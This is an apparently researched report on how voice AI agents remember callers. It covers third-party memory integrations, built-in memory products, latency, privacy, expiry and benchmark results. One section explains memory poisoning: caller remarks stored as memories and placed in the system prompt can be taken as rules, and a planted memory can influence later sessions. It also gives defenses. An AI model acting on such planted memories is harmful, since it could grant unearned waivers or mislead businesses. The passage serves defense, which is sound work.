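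A person should review the mortgage applicants the Routine refuses. If it wrongly passes someone, the adviser finds the problem at the next step, but no later step catches a wrongful refusal, and the applicant may simply go to another lender. If 200 out of 1,000 applicants fail the pre-screen and each review takes three minutes, the reviews take ten hours of staff time, which is not much for applicants who might each borrow £200,000.

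A person should also approve changes to money or identity that are hard to undo, such as a large refund or a change to the phone number that receives an account's security codes. A shop might base approval on the amount, letting a Routine refund £20 automatically but sending a £2,000 refund to a manager.

ElevenAgents already supports some of this. In August, ElevenLabs added a way for developers' apps to respond when a tool needs approval, if the tool is connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Murphy's description of Routines doesn't mention an approval step, but it would be odd to omit one from a system that can write to a customer database.

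Few callers will wait in silence for a manager's approval, so the Routine should either get approval before it dials or tell the caller that someone will confirm later. The approver also needs enough information to disagree. Before refusing an applicant, the manager should see the income in the application beside the transcript sentence it came from. A manager who sees only "Refuse application 5512?" and two buttons can't tell whether the recorded income matches what the applicant said.

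## Memory added to ElevenLabs agents with outside software

Developers can use outside software instead of waiting for Memory. Mem0, Zep and SurrealDB each sell software that stores what people tell AI agents, and have published instructions for connecting it to an ElevenLabs agent. The three designs read and write memories at different points in a call, which affects how long the caller waits and what the agent is likely to miss.

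A good test of memory is a customer who mentions his move to Mill Lane during a March call about a bill, then calls again in April.

### Mem0: tools for saving and searching

Mem0's *ElevenLabs*, an integration guide, gives the agent one tool to save memories and another to search them. The system prompt includes instructions on when to use each. If a customer mentions an upcoming move in March, the language model has to identify it as worth saving and call the first tool with a sentence such as "The customer is moving to 14 Mill Lane on 28 March". In April, the model calls the second tool with a query. Mem0 searches the customer's memories by meaning, and the developer's program joins the results into one text for the agent.

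Because the agent saves the note during the call, it can read the note back for the customer to correct. But the model has to initiate the save while also sorting out a bill. If it doesn't, the move isn't recorded in Mem0.

In Mem0's sample conversation, the agent has stored blue as the user's favourite colour. When the user says it's actually green, the agent saves a second memory. Unless Mem0 replaces the older memory in storage, a later search could return both colours, with no dates in the sample code's results to show the agent which is newer. The same problem would cause more trouble with a home address.

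The sample program suits one person talking to a computer. It uses the computer's microphone and reads a single user ID from its settings when it starts, so everyone who talks to that copy shares one memory. A phone company would have to set the ID for each call.

The phone company would also have to move both tools to its own server. Mem0 registers them as client tools, which run in the application that holds the conversation, and someone calling from an ordinary phone has no such application. ElevenLabs' *Tools* warns that if the application is on a user's device, the user can see every tool call and send back any result, including an invented memory. The program also contains the key to the developer's Mem0 account, which shouldn't be on a customer's laptop.

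### Zep: a proxy in front of the language model

Zep's *ElevenLabs Agents* rejects tools for memory because they add a delay and because the model may skip a necessary search. It instead uses a proxy, a server between ElevenLabs and the language model. The developer selects "Custom LLM" in the agent's settings and enters the proxy's address, and ElevenLabs sends its requests there.

When the customer mentions his move, the proxy passes his latest message to Zep, which stores it and returns the information it already has about him in the same step. The proxy adds this context to the request and forwards the request to the model. The proxy then streams the reply back to ElevenLabs and saves a copy in Zep. In April, the proxy does the same from his first sentence, so the lookup never depends on the model requesting it.

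When a conversation starts on a website, the page passes the user's ID to ElevenLabs, which includes it in each request to the proxy. Zep generates its own IDs for people and conversations, so the business has to keep a list that matches them to its own. Phone calls don't go through a web page, so the business's server would have to supply the ID some other way.

Saving on every request can put errors in the saved conversation. ElevenLabs sends a request to the custom model when it detects that the caller has probably finished, and one turn can produce several requests. Zep's sample code saves the latest message each time without checking for repeats, so it could store "I'm moving on the 28th" twice, or only half of it if the customer paused partway through. It could also save a reply that he interrupted and never heard. A careful developer would check for duplicates and compare the saved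 conversation with the final transcript.

The proxy is also a single point of failure. If it breaks, the agent loses its connection to the language model, whereas an agent with a broken memory tool can still talk to the customer, but without his history.

### SurrealDB: a recall tool and a webhook

With SurrealDB, some of the memory work happens during the call and some after it. During the call, the agent can use a recall tool on the business's server. The model writes the search query, and a dynamic variable supplies the customer's ID. ElevenLabs' *Server tools* explains that the model normally fills in a tool's parameters from the conversation, so without the variable it could take the ID from whatever the caller said.

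After the call, ElevenLabs sends the transcript to the business through a webhook, and the server stores every turn. Nobody has to recognise in March that the move will matter in April. The whole design fits in two short functions:

```
# During the call, when the agent uses the tool
function recall_memory(query, user_id):
    if the request lacks the shared secret: reject it
    if user_id is missing: return "No memories"
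    results = search(user_id, query, limit = 8)
    if the search takes over 0.3 seconds: return "No memories"
    return results

# After the call, when ElevenLabs sends the webhook
function call_ended(message):
    if the signature is invalid: reject it
    call = message.data
    if call.user_id is missing: return OK
    if already_saved(call.conversation_id): return OK
    save(call.user_id, call.conversation_id, call.transcript)
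    return OK
```

This version adds a time limit and a check for repeated deliveries to SurrealDB's sample, and takes the customer's ID from a different place. SurrealDB's code looks for the ID in the call's metadata and defaults to "anonymous" if it finds none. ElevenLabs' *Post-call webhooks* lists the ID one level higher, beside the transcript. If real messages follow that structure, SurrealDB's code stores every call under "anonymous", and the April search under the customer's own ID finds nothing. Two of ElevenLabs' own code examples contain the same mistake. If a developer tried to fix the empty search by also searching under "anonymous", every caller would have access to everyone else's conversations.

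Even with the right ID, the recall tool may not find the move. If the customer opens the April call with a question about his bill, the model will probably search for billing problems, and the eight best matches could easily leave out Mill Lane. In ElevenLabs' advertised example, the agent raises the subject itself, which is hard to do if it has to search for the subject first.

ElevenLabs suggests a simpler arrangement that avoids this. The webhook stores the conversation and a list of topics from its summary, and the business passes the topics to the next call as a dynamic variable. The agent then has information about the move before the customer speaks. In ElevenLabs' sample code, though, each call's topics replace the previous call's, so if the customer had also called about a faulty router in late March, the list would no longer have included the move.

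Both webhook designs add a call to memory after a delay, because ElevenLabs doesn't send the transcript until it has finished analysing the conversation. If a customer's call drops and they ring straight back, the agent may have no record of the first call. Zep's *Using Memory* describes a similar delay, in which new messages can take a few minutes to appear in the stored context.

ElevenLabs also turns off a webhook after ten failures in a row if its last success was more than a week ago. The agent would keep answering calls but stop adding to its memory, and callers might not notice.

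### How long the caller waits

In ElevenLabs' sample webhook message, the language model produces its first output after 0.37 seconds and its first full sentence after 0.56 seconds. These timings come from a single reply but allow a rough comparison.

It is reasonable to assume that a memory lookup takes 0.25 seconds, since Zep's *Building Voice Agents with Memory* advertises that 95% of Zep's retrievals take less time than that. With a proxy, the first sentence would be ready after 0.25 + 0.56 = 0.81 seconds. With a recall tool, the model first has to call the tool and then write its reply in a second request, so the total is about 0.37 + 0.25 + 0.56 = 1.18 seconds. Memory therefore adds 0.25 seconds with a proxy and 0.62 seconds with a tool. Speech recognition and synthesis take extra time in both cases.

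The proxy adds its delay to every reply, whereas a recall tool may run only once or twice in a call. Over twenty replies, the proxy adds five seconds in total, while two recalls add 1.24 seconds. But callers notice one long silence more than twenty short ones, and ElevenLabs sends requests early, while the caller is still finishing a sentence, which may hide some of the proxy's delay. One of Mem0's sample prompts suggests that the agent search on every turn, which would add the recall tool's longer delay to every reply. Another Mem0 prompt limits the routine search to the start of the conversation, which is more sensible for a phone call.

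An average also doesn't show how often lookups are slow. If 5% of lookups take longer than 0.25 seconds and the delays are independent, a call with twenty lookups has a 64% chance of including at least one that slow. Zep advises developers to measure retrieval times with their own data and network, since their results may not match its advertised figure.

Saving memories can also add delay. Mem0's save tool makes the agent wait for a confirmation it doesn't need, so running the tool in the background would be better. SurrealDB's webhook adds no delay because it runs after the customer hangs up.

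ElevenLabs has several ways to fill the silence while a caller waits. By default, the platform uses a tool's recent speed to decide whether the agent speaks before calling it. The business can also have ElevenLabs play a typing sound. For a slow proxy, ElevenLabs' *Integrate your own model* recommends starting the reply with a phrase such as "Let me think about that...". This sounds natural once, but callers would find it very annoying before every answer.

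In ElevenLabs' software kit, a business can't set a webhook tool's time limit below five seconds, which is far too long to wait for an optional memory. The recall function above therefore stops waiting after 0.3 seconds and lets the conversation continue.

### Which companies receive the conversation

ElevenLabs and the language model's provider handle the conversation in all three designs. The memory company also receives data, and the amount varies a lot.

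| | Mem0 | Zep | SurrealDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads memories | When the agent searches | On every model request | When the agent uses the recall tool |
| Writes memories | When the agent saves a note | On every model request | After the call |
| Delay, using the figures above | 0.62 seconds per search, plus any wait for saving | 0.25 seconds per reply | 0.62 seconds per recall |
| Identifies the caller by | An ID in the program's settings | An ID from the web page | An ID in a dynamic variable and in the webhook |
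| Memory service receives | Notes and search queries | Both sides of the conversation | Search queries and the full transcript |

Mem0's design shares the least data, although a model that saves too much could still send Mem0 someone's medical history. The business has to run a server for Zep's proxy or SurrealDB's two functions. If it rents that server, the hosting company also handles the data.

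Each extra copy of a customer's data makes deletion harder, because ElevenLabs' retention settings don't apply to copies held elsewhere. If the customer asks the phone company to forget his old address, staff have to delete it from both ElevenLabs and the memory service.

None of these designs checks who is calling. They use an ID to choose a record and rely on the business to supply the right ID. Oracle's *Security Considerations* states the general rule that a user ID supplied by a caller is "a scoping value, not proof of identity".

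### Keeping a caller's words out of the system prompt

Language models give the system prompt, or a similar "developer" message, priority over what the user says. A memory contains words from a caller, so its position in the request affects how much authority the model gives those words.

Suppose the customer says in March, "Put on my file that I never pay late fees." An accurate summary might read "Customer never pays late fees". If the business inserts that line into the system prompt in April, alongside its real rules, the model could easily mistake the line for one of them. This could happen even if the customer wasn't trying to trick anyone and may only have meant that he always pays on time.

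Zep's *Memory security best practices* tells developers to keep retrieved text out of system and developer messages. Zep's proxy puts the text in a separate message with the same priority as the user's own words. According to Zep, putting labels or quotation marks around a memory in the system prompt isn't enough, because the model can still follow an instruction inside them. Zep used to recommend putting retrieved text in the system prompt, in an older page called *Using Memory*.

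The safest place for memories depends on the model. For Anthropic's Claude models, Zep prefers to return them as the result of a real tool call, because Anthropic's documentation says Claude treats tool results with the most scepticism. Zep makes its main exception for voice agents, which often can't tolerate the extra delay. For them, it accepts an ordinary user message that clearly marks the memory as data and contains no more than the turn needs. The slower designs from Mem0 and SurrealDB therefore have an advantage, provided ElevenLabs passes their results to the model as tool results.

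ElevenLabs' list of previous topics is more exposed because the topics come from a summary of what the caller said, and a dynamic variable often goes into the system prompt. One compromise would be to limit variables in the system prompt to fixed values, such as a language chosen from a list, and to send free text by another route.

Careful placement reduces the risk, but a model can still act on a false memory in an ordinary message. A false memory can do more harm than a trick confined to one call. Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* points out that one planted message can influence sessions long after the attacker has left. Microsoft describes screening memories for such attacks before they enter an agent's context. Zep's stronger protection is to have ordinary software authorise every sensitive action. When the agent tries to waive a late fee, the billing system should check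 whether the customer qualifies without relying on the agent's memory.

### Resumable text sessions

In October, ElevenLabs introduced an experimental feature that resembles memory, but its purpose is to let a text chat continue after a dropped connection or a reloaded page. The chat window keeps the transcript, and the server sends back the history when the window reconnects. If the visitor presses "End chat", the window discards the stored conversation.

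A resumable session restores one interrupted conversation in full. It doesn't pick out facts or combine several conversations, and it relies on a session token rather than the visitor's identity. If the moving customer's browser crashes halfway through a chat, it can save him from typing his new address again, but it won't help when he phones in April.

### What built-in memory might simplify

ElevenLabs hasn't published Memory's design, so any comparison with these integrations is inference. Most obviously, a business probably wouldn't need to run a proxy, verify webhook signatures or match two sets of IDs, and a small shop without developers could use Memory. ElevenLabs also knows which of its early requests it discarded and which replies the caller heard, so it could avoid saving the duplicates that a proxy might. If ElevenLabs loads the record before the first turn, the agent could mention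 the move without searching for it. One fewer company might store the conversation.

In exchange, the business could lose control over how memory works. With its own server, it can choose the database, limit what a search returns and decide where a memory goes in the model's request. If Memory always put the record in the system prompt, a business might be unable to follow Zep's advice. It could also have more trouble switching to another voice platform, or using the same memories in another company's chat agent, unless ElevenLabs offers a way to export them. The trade would be reasonable for a shop that only wants to remember who prefers Spanish, but a bank would probably want to see where the record goes before using Memory.

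## Built-in memory at Speechify, D-ID, PolyAI, Twilio and Salesforce

Several companies already sell agents with built-in memory and have published how it works. Speechify is the most similar to ElevenLabs, because both started in synthetic speech and both condense each call after the caller hangs up. D-ID sells agents with animated video faces, PolyAI sells phone agents to call centres, and Salesforce is best known for its CRM. Their designs and Twilio's show the choices ElevenLabs has to make for Memory.

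### From one call to the next at Speechify

Speechify's *Memory* describes four steps: extraction, embedding, retrieval and injection. The 10 March call, in which the phone customer mentioned his move and his preferred time to talk, shows how the steps work together.

When he hangs up, the server sends the transcript to a small language model, which returns up to five short facts about him, each with a confidence score. It might return the move with a score of 0.9 and his preferred time with 0.95. According to Speechify's *Add memory*, staff can read the new facts on the conversation's page within about ten seconds.

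The server then embeds each fact, which means another model turns the sentence into a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity. If the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, this means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If each list had only two numbers, the fact about the move might be (0.8, 0.6) and a question about changing an address (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, even if the sentences had no words in common. A question about a bill, at (0.6, −0.8), would score 0.

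When the customer calls again on 9 April, the server chooses which facts to load before he speaks. As late as June 2026, Speechify's *Memory* described ranking facts by similarity and recency and loading the top ten. By July, the company had changed the ranking to confidence multiplied by a recency factor. It explains that at the start of a call, the caller hasn't said anything to compare the facts with. Speechify still embeds every fact, but the retrieval it now describes doesn't use the embeddings.

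Speechify doesn't publish the recency factor. If it halves every 30 days, and the customer also called on 30 March about a faulty router, the April ranking might look like this:

| Fact | Confidence | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about a faulty router | 0.70 | 10 days | 0.56 |
| Can only talk after 5 pm | 0.95 | 30 days | 0.48 |
| Moving to 14 Mill Lane on 28 March | 0.90 | 30 days | 0.45 |

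The move comes last, although it matters most in April, because the formula doesn't account for a fact's subject or any date in it. The order doesn't matter while all three facts fit. But three calls can produce 15 facts if the caller talks a lot, and if Speechify still loads only ten, facts from the oldest call are the most likely to be left out.

Facts with a confidence below 0.5 never reach the agent, though staff can still see them. A hesitant remark such as "we might be moving in the spring" could easily score below that threshold.

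Finally, the server inserts the chosen facts into the system prompt at a placeholder that the business has to add. If the business doesn't add it, Speechify still collects facts, but the agent never uses them.

Because the facts arrive before the first turn, the agent can bring up the move unprompted, which is difficult with SurrealDB's recall tool. But the facts go into the system prompt, and Zep advises developers not to put a caller's words there. Tyler Weitzman, Speechify's co-founder and head of AI, acknowledges the danger in SimbaVoice's *Building a Conversation Memory Layer for Voice Agents* and recommends cleaning stored summaries before an agent reuses them.

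The facts can also go stale because of their wording. The sample list in an April version of Speechify's *Memory* includes "Caller has a Premium plan renewal due next month." If the model writes this in March and the agent reads it in April, the agent will put the renewal in May instead of April. Another line describes what the caller asked "last call", which may be wrong by the call after next. The extractor could avoid both problems by writing out the dates.

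### What the extractor keeps and discards

Speechify's extractor keeps preferences, identifiers, commitments, recurring needs and constraints. It discards one-off facts, passing details such as the caller's mood or the weather, and sensitive information such as health details, card numbers and passwords. Speechify has tuned it to return nothing rather than invent filler, so it extracts no facts from many calls.

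These rules leave room for judgement. A house move is a one-off event, but it is the kind of fact that would help in a later call. The rule on health is good for privacy, but it could remove something the caller wants the agent to remember. If a man explains that he is hard of hearing and needs the agent to speak slowly, the extractor would ideally drop the diagnosis and keep "prefers slow speech". Testing is needed to find out whether a small model does this reliably.

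Twilio's *Conversation Memory key terms* defines observations as free-form notes on a customer's behaviour, mood, preferences or circumstances. One of its examples is "User appeared frustrated when describing issues with their cell provider." Weitzman, by contrast, advises against storing an agent's interpretation of a caller's mood, which he calls "creepy and often wrong". A note that someone was annoyed in March is unlikely to help an agent in April, and could make the agent apologise to a cheerful caller. The complaint behind the mood is more useful, because a sales agent could offer that customer a better network.

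Twilio also does less to keep out sensitive details. In its *Conversation Memory overview*, Twilio tells businesses not to use the product with sensitive information about people. The product's prompt includes an instruction to leave out the kinds of data that European law specially protects, such as health and religion, but Twilio describes this as minimal screening and asks businesses to review the results.

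PolyAI avoids the problem because it doesn't use an extractor after the call. Its memory, which is in early access, consists of named fields such as "booking day" and "preferred language". The business chooses the fields, and PolyAI sets them up. During a call, the business's code can set a field's value, which the system saves when the conversation ends.

### Fixed fields and free-text facts

With fixed fields, a business can predict what its agent will remember. PolyAI's memory won't include a remark about a divorce unless someone puts it in a field meant for something else, and it won't include the house move unless someone has created a field for it. A free-text system could keep both, but the business would have to read the notes to find out what was stored.

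Fields are also easier than sentences for ordinary software to use. If the moving date has its own field, a Routine could compare it with today's date in one line of code. With a sentence such as "Caller is moving at the end of the month", a language model would first have to work out which month.

A business can combine the two. In an August tutorial, Twilio (2026) showed developers how to extract a customer's preferred language, car model and colour from conversation summaries and save them as traits, Twilio's name for structured facts. Observations and summaries can hold everything else. Weitzman recommends starting with an ordinary database of fields and adding search by meaning once there is enough history to search. This is reasonable advice for a shop, which probably knows in advance most of what it will need to remember, such as names, delivery instructions and the best time to call.

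Salesforce's *Agentic Memory* divides free-text memories into episodic memory, which summarizes one conversation, and semantic memory, which holds facts and preferences built up over many. Each preference has a confidence score between 0 and 1, capped at 0.75 if the model inferred the preference. If a customer says he can only talk after 5 pm, that preference can therefore score higher than one inferred from his habit of calling in the evenings. Speechify's scores also come from a model, but there is no such rule in its documentation.

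### Ten short notes or a growing history

D-ID stores very little about each user. According to D-ID's *Overview*, each user's record holds at most ten items of up to 150 characters, for a total of 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words. The extractor runs only on conversations of at least four messages. When the record is full, the system removes items based on their priority and how recently they changed.

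The sample record in D-ID's *Quickstart* has two items: the user prefers morning meetings, with a priority of 3, and is training for a half-marathon in May, with a priority of 4. A record this short fits into every prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search it and can't retrieve the wrong part. A person could also check it in a minute. But if a customer mentions ten new things that the model ranks as more important, the cap pushes out older items that are still useful, such as a request to call after 5 pm.

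Twilio is much less selective. For billing, it expects each conversation to produce about ten observations of 200 characters, plus a summary of about 1,000 characters. A single call could produce more than all the text D-ID keeps about a person. After twelve calls, a Twilio profile could contain 24,000 characters of observations and 12,000 of summaries, though Twilio merges some observations.

An agent can't sensibly read all of that before every reply, so it has to search. Twilio's *Conversation Memory concepts* describes a function called Recall, which combines search by meaning with search for exact words. Exact-word search helps with names and order numbers, which search by meaning may not tell apart. If the agent doesn't supply a query, Recall infers one from the last ten turns. In text chats that use Twilio's agent framework, Recall searches on every turn. In phone calls, the business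 chooses how often to search, because each search can delay the reply.

Recall can still miss the house move if the last ten turns are all about a bill. When an agent searches without specifying a conversation, Twilio returns the most recent observations and summaries instead. A business could run this kind of search at the start of the call and then search by meaning as the conversation develops, which would cover both cases reasonably well.

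The fuller history also costs more to produce. Twilio runs one process for observations and another for the summary, and charges for the characters that go in and out of each. It estimates that a 6,000-character transcript would use 10,000 characters for the observations and 11,000 for the summary, in total 3.5 times the length of the transcript. If a conversation goes quiet and resumes, the observation process may run more than once. Twilio also charges for searches that run successfully, even if they return no results.

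Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan, in *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*, describe the same difficulty from Salesforce's side: storing too much creates noise, and storing too little makes the memory useless. Their system uses what they call write gates to control what enters the memory and read gates to limit what comes back. It uses smaller models for simpler steps, such as picking out possible memories, and larger ones for harder reasoning.

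### When a new fact contradicts an old one

Twilio compares each new observation with the existing ones. If the new observation neither matches nor conflicts with an existing one, Twilio adds it. If it adds detail to an existing observation or contradicts it, Twilio updates the existing one. For example, if a customer's favourite dish was sushi and is now pizza, pizza replaces sushi. But Twilio discards a contradictory observation that lacks concrete detail or evidence.

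The last rule protects the record from misheard remarks, but it could cause trouble when a customer has moved. A customer who says "Oh, I don't live there any more" contradicts the stored address without giving a new one, so Twilio might discard the remark and keep the wrong address. If the customer gives the new address, it overwrites the old one, and the agent may no longer understand a question about the final bill for Station Road.

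Reconciliation can remove an outdated fact, but it can also spread an extraction error. If the model interprets "we're moving my mother" as a move by the caller, the mistake could replace a correct address. Twilio therefore overstates the benefit when it promotes reconciliation as a way to prevent hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce.

Salesforce's records are better suited to the house move. Salesforce's *Ai Participant Insight DMO* lists the fields of a stored memory, including its status, expiry date and a reference to the source conversation. When a newer memory supersedes an old one, the system marks the old one inactive, which keeps it out of searches for active memories. An agent with access to inactive records could still explain the final bill. Staff could also follow the reference to the original conversation and learn that the customer was talking about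 his mother.

A conflict between the memory and the CRM is harder to settle. Bhonsle and colleagues give trusted company records priority over casual remarks. This rule works well for a credit limit, but on 9 April it would favour the customer's old address. The engineers also want the memory to record uncertainty when sources disagree, which would give the agent a reason to ask the customer.

At PolyAI, a new value in a field replaces the old one unless the business writes code to prevent it. Speechify's documentation doesn't describe any comparison between old and new facts. Speechify ranks a newer fact above an older one with the same confidence, but both could still appear in the prompt.

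### One record per person or one per agent

Speechify stores memories separately for each combination of agent and caller, so a support agent's notes don't reach the sales agent. By default, D-ID instead shares one record per user among all of a business's agents, although the business can give an agent its own. Twilio makes one profile available to both human and AI agents across phone calls, texts, WhatsApp and email.

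Salesforce links memories to what it calls a unified individual, a single identity that stays the same across agents and channels. Its documentation is unclear about how much agents share. Salesforce says that any agent dealing with the person within the same data space can use the stored facts and preferences, but also that each agent "reads its own data only". A business would need to test its access settings before relying on either description.

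Shared memory is an important part of Salesforce's sales pitch. *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the company announced a product called Agent Memory on 3 December. In one example, a customer tells a sales agent that their company plans to expand into Europe, and a marketing agent can use this later, as the customer would probably expect.

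Sharing also makes it more important to identify people correctly. Speechify relies on an ID from the business and skips anonymous website visitors. PolyAI uses the caller's phone number and plans to add support for email addresses and account numbers. It suggests that an agent could remember whether a caller has been verified, which seems unwise when several people may use the same phone. A former partner could call from the old home number and be treated as the verified subscriber.

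Twilio matches people by user ID, email address and phone number. If these point to two existing profiles, it checks the business's rules and may merge them. Suppose a woman's profile contains the household phone number and her husband's contains the family email address. If she calls from that phone and gives that email address, Twilio could merge the two profiles, putting her preferences and details of his house move in the same record. To separate them, someone would have to work out who made each remark. Twilio's typical priority order reduces this risk by putting a stable user ID first, then email, then phone.

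### Expiry and deletion

Speechify, D-ID and PolyAI all have a 90-day limit. Speechify's is a default that the business can change or remove. D-ID deletes a record after 90 days of inactivity, so the record of someone who returns every two months could last for years. PolyAI's 90 days is a maximum, which the company attributes to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

Speechify justifies its default partly by saying that most callers won't remember what they told a bot six months ago. That is a good reason not to surprise people with old remarks, but it doesn't justify making them repeat a delivery instruction every few months. A 90-day memory is also nearly useless to an insurer whose customers call once a year to renew. Notes about future plans can also be deleted too early. D-ID's sample includes a note from 15 June about a half-marathon the following May. If the user didn't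 come back, the system would delete the note in September, eight months before the race.

How long Salesforce keeps a memory depends on its type. Facts and conversation summaries last indefinitely unless the business deletes them, while preferences fade unless the customer's later conversations reinforce them. This makes sense because a preference for morning calls is more likely to change than a birthday. But some facts, such as an address, can change at any time, so the business still needs the date field.

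An expiry period can fail if the system keeps copying old information into new records. PolyAI tries to prevent this by having its repeat-caller statistics refer only to the first call within the period. A chain of linked calls could otherwise identify someone after the period ends. PolyAI also tells developers to round stored times to the nearest hour.

Deletion on request isn't always immediate. Speechify's *Delete Memories by Caller* describes a command that makes all of one agent's memories of a caller unreachable at once. A later job erases them from the database after the business's retention period. With the default setting, the text of a memory deleted in April could remain there into July. If the business has removed the retention limit, it is unclear when the job would erase anything. The number that the command returns as evidence for an audit is a count of memories hidden, not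 erased.

| | Speechify | D-ID | PolyAI | Twilio | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Up to 5 new facts per call | Up to 10 items of 150 characters per record | Values in named fields | Traits, identifiers, observations and summaries | Facts, preferences and conversation summaries |
| Who decides what to store | A small language model | A language model | The business | A language model for observations and summaries, the business for traits | A language model, subject to the system's filters |
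| How it identifies the caller | An ID from the business | An ID from the business | Phone number | Matching IDs, emails and phone numbers | One identity across channels |
| Whether agents share memories | No | Yes, by default | Not stated | Yes | Yes, subject to access rules |
| When memories expire | 90 days by default | After 90 days of inactivity | After 90 days at most | No period stated | Preferences fade, the rest stays |
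| How deletion works | By caller: hidden at once, erased later | Automatic at expiry | Automatic at expiry | The business can delete memories | The business can delete memories |

### Claims about time saved

Twilio advertises that its memory shortens calls and reduces customers' frustration. Salesforce's *Agentic Memory and Context in Data 360* says agents will resolve technical problems faster because customers won't have to repeat themselves. Both claims are plausible, but neither company supports its claim with a measurement in these materials.

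The time saved could easily be small. If 40% of callers are returning customers and memory saves each of them 15 seconds, the average call becomes six seconds shorter. If those customers also have to spend 20 seconds reading out a code they wouldn't otherwise need, their calls get longer.

Weitzman's advice on when not to use memory is more convincing, because his company sells it. He recommends leaving it out for one-off tasks such as order status and password resets, for large numbers of anonymous callers, and for a business's first agent. For other uses, a business could turn memory on for a random half of its returning callers, then compare the two groups on how long calls take and how many people have to call back.

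## Tests of whether AI agents remember correctly

Researchers test an agent's memory with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of conversations and questions with known answers. Most current work builds on two benchmarks from 2024, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. In both, a system takes in a long series of conversations and then answers questions about them.

### Near-perfect scores on the original tests

LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about only ten conversation histories. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with a history of about 50 sessions. The best reported scores are now above 90% on both tests. In August, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reported 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo. In October, *MemStrata* (2026) reported 95% on LongMemEval and 90.9% on LoCoMo for a system that answers with a fairly small local model.

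Scores on LoCoMo have little room left to improve. According to *DolphinBench* (2026), an independent audit found mistakes in the answer key for 99 of the 1,540 questions on which developers usually report results. Under strict marking, a system with perfect memory would therefore score about 93.6%. But the audit also found lenient marking, with one automatic judge accepting about 63% of answers that were on topic but deliberately wrong.

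Off-the-shelf products have scored lower in independent tests. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) compared several memory systems in November, using the same language model and prompts for each. On LongMemEval, the paper's own prototype scored 73.2% and Mem0 71.0%. The comparison didn't include the two record holders, and different settings could change the results. Still, a business that installs a memory product with ordinary settings can probably expect a score closer to 70% than 95%.

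The original tests also contain few of the cases that matter most on a customer call. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) points out that LoCoMo has no facts that change, and LongMemEval has only simple changes. LoCoMo has 446 questions about things nobody said, which test whether a system admits that it has no answer, but the headline scores leave them out.

### Facts that change without an announcement

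People rarely tell a company when a fact about them is no longer true. Someone who said they lived in Seattle may later mention setting up utilities in a Portland apartment. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind, with the two remarks hidden among unrelated conversations. Each scenario has three questions: one about whether the old fact still holds, one that wrongly assumes it does, and one that requires the new fact without mentioning either fact.

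The table shows the share of correct answers when the old and new remarks were about the same fact, such as a home address. The sample questions are illustrative. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the whole history, LightMem was the best existing memory system in the test, and CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype.

| Type of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does she still live in Seattle?" | 92% | 52.5% | 91% |
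| "Since she lives in Seattle, which gym should she join?" | 30% | 1% | 78% |
| "Can you find me a dentist near home?" | 71% | 23.5% | 32% |

The middle row shows a risk in writing instructions for an agent. If a Routine instructs the agent to "confirm the engineer's visit to 3 Station Road", the task already contains the old address, which the agent may never question. It would be safer to have the agent ask where the engineer should go.

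Scores were lower still when a change to one fact affected another. For example, someone who breaks a leg will probably stop cycling to work, but cycling doesn't come up again in the history. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the direct question fell from 92% to 69% in these scenarios.

For questions with a false assumption, LightMem's search returned the new remark 77.5% of the time, but 99% of the answers in those cases were wrong. The old remark usually ranked first. LightMem had also checked whether to retire the old facts when the new ones arrived, but it marked only 3.3% of the old entries it found as needing an update.

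When a new fact arrives, CUPMem has a language model decide, before anyone asks a question, whether each related old fact should stay, become history, be replaced or count as unknown. This raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68% with the same small language model. The result supports ElevenLabs' plan to have the agent retire the old address, although CUPMem still did poorly at using the new fact unprompted.

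Newer language models have narrowed the gap. When Goel and colleagues reran the scenarios in November with a more recent model, Mem0 answered 48.3% of the questions correctly, up from 8.3% originally. A model that received the entire history answered 69.8% correctly. The two tests used different prompts and judges, so the size of Mem0's improvement is approximate.

Old facts also pile up over time. Uddin and colleagues simulated ten users over periods from a week to a quarter and deducted points when an answer relied on an obsolete fact. For example, an answer that contains all three facts it needs scores 0.75 instead of 1 if it also includes an obsolete one. On questions that required remembering facts, Mem0's score fell from 40.4 out of 100 after a week to 19.9 after a quarter. However, the simulated users averaged almost 2,000 sessions in a quarter, or about 22 a day, which is far more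 often than almost anyone calls a phone company.

### Extraction, updating and retrieval

A wrong answer about a customer's address can have three causes inside the memory system. Extraction may have missed the new address, updating may have left the old one in force, or retrieval may have failed to find the right record. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested extraction and updating separately. They created 20 simulated users, about 15,000 facts to remember and 3,467 questions. These are the results for the shorter of their two sets of conversations:

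| System | Facts extracted | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

Some of the researchers work at MemTensor, the company behind the winning system, MemOS, so its lead should be treated with some caution. The results for the other systems are still informative. Nearly all the failed updates were omissions. Mem0, for example, missed 74% of the changes but recorded fewer than 1% incorrectly. At a phone company, such a system would leave many old addresses in place but invent few.

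A system can also extract too much. In the test, the assistant mentioned false details that the user never confirmed. MemOS ignored only 45% of these, while Memobase ignored 81%, partly because it stored little overall. A voice agent could make the same mistake if it suggested "Thursday afternoons, then?" and saved this as a preference when the caller changed the subject.

Rules about what not to store are also imperfect. Goel and colleagues tested a filter with rules against storing certain categories of information, such as health. The filter let through at most 15.6% of the forbidden facts, but it also caused about the same share of permitted facts to be lost.

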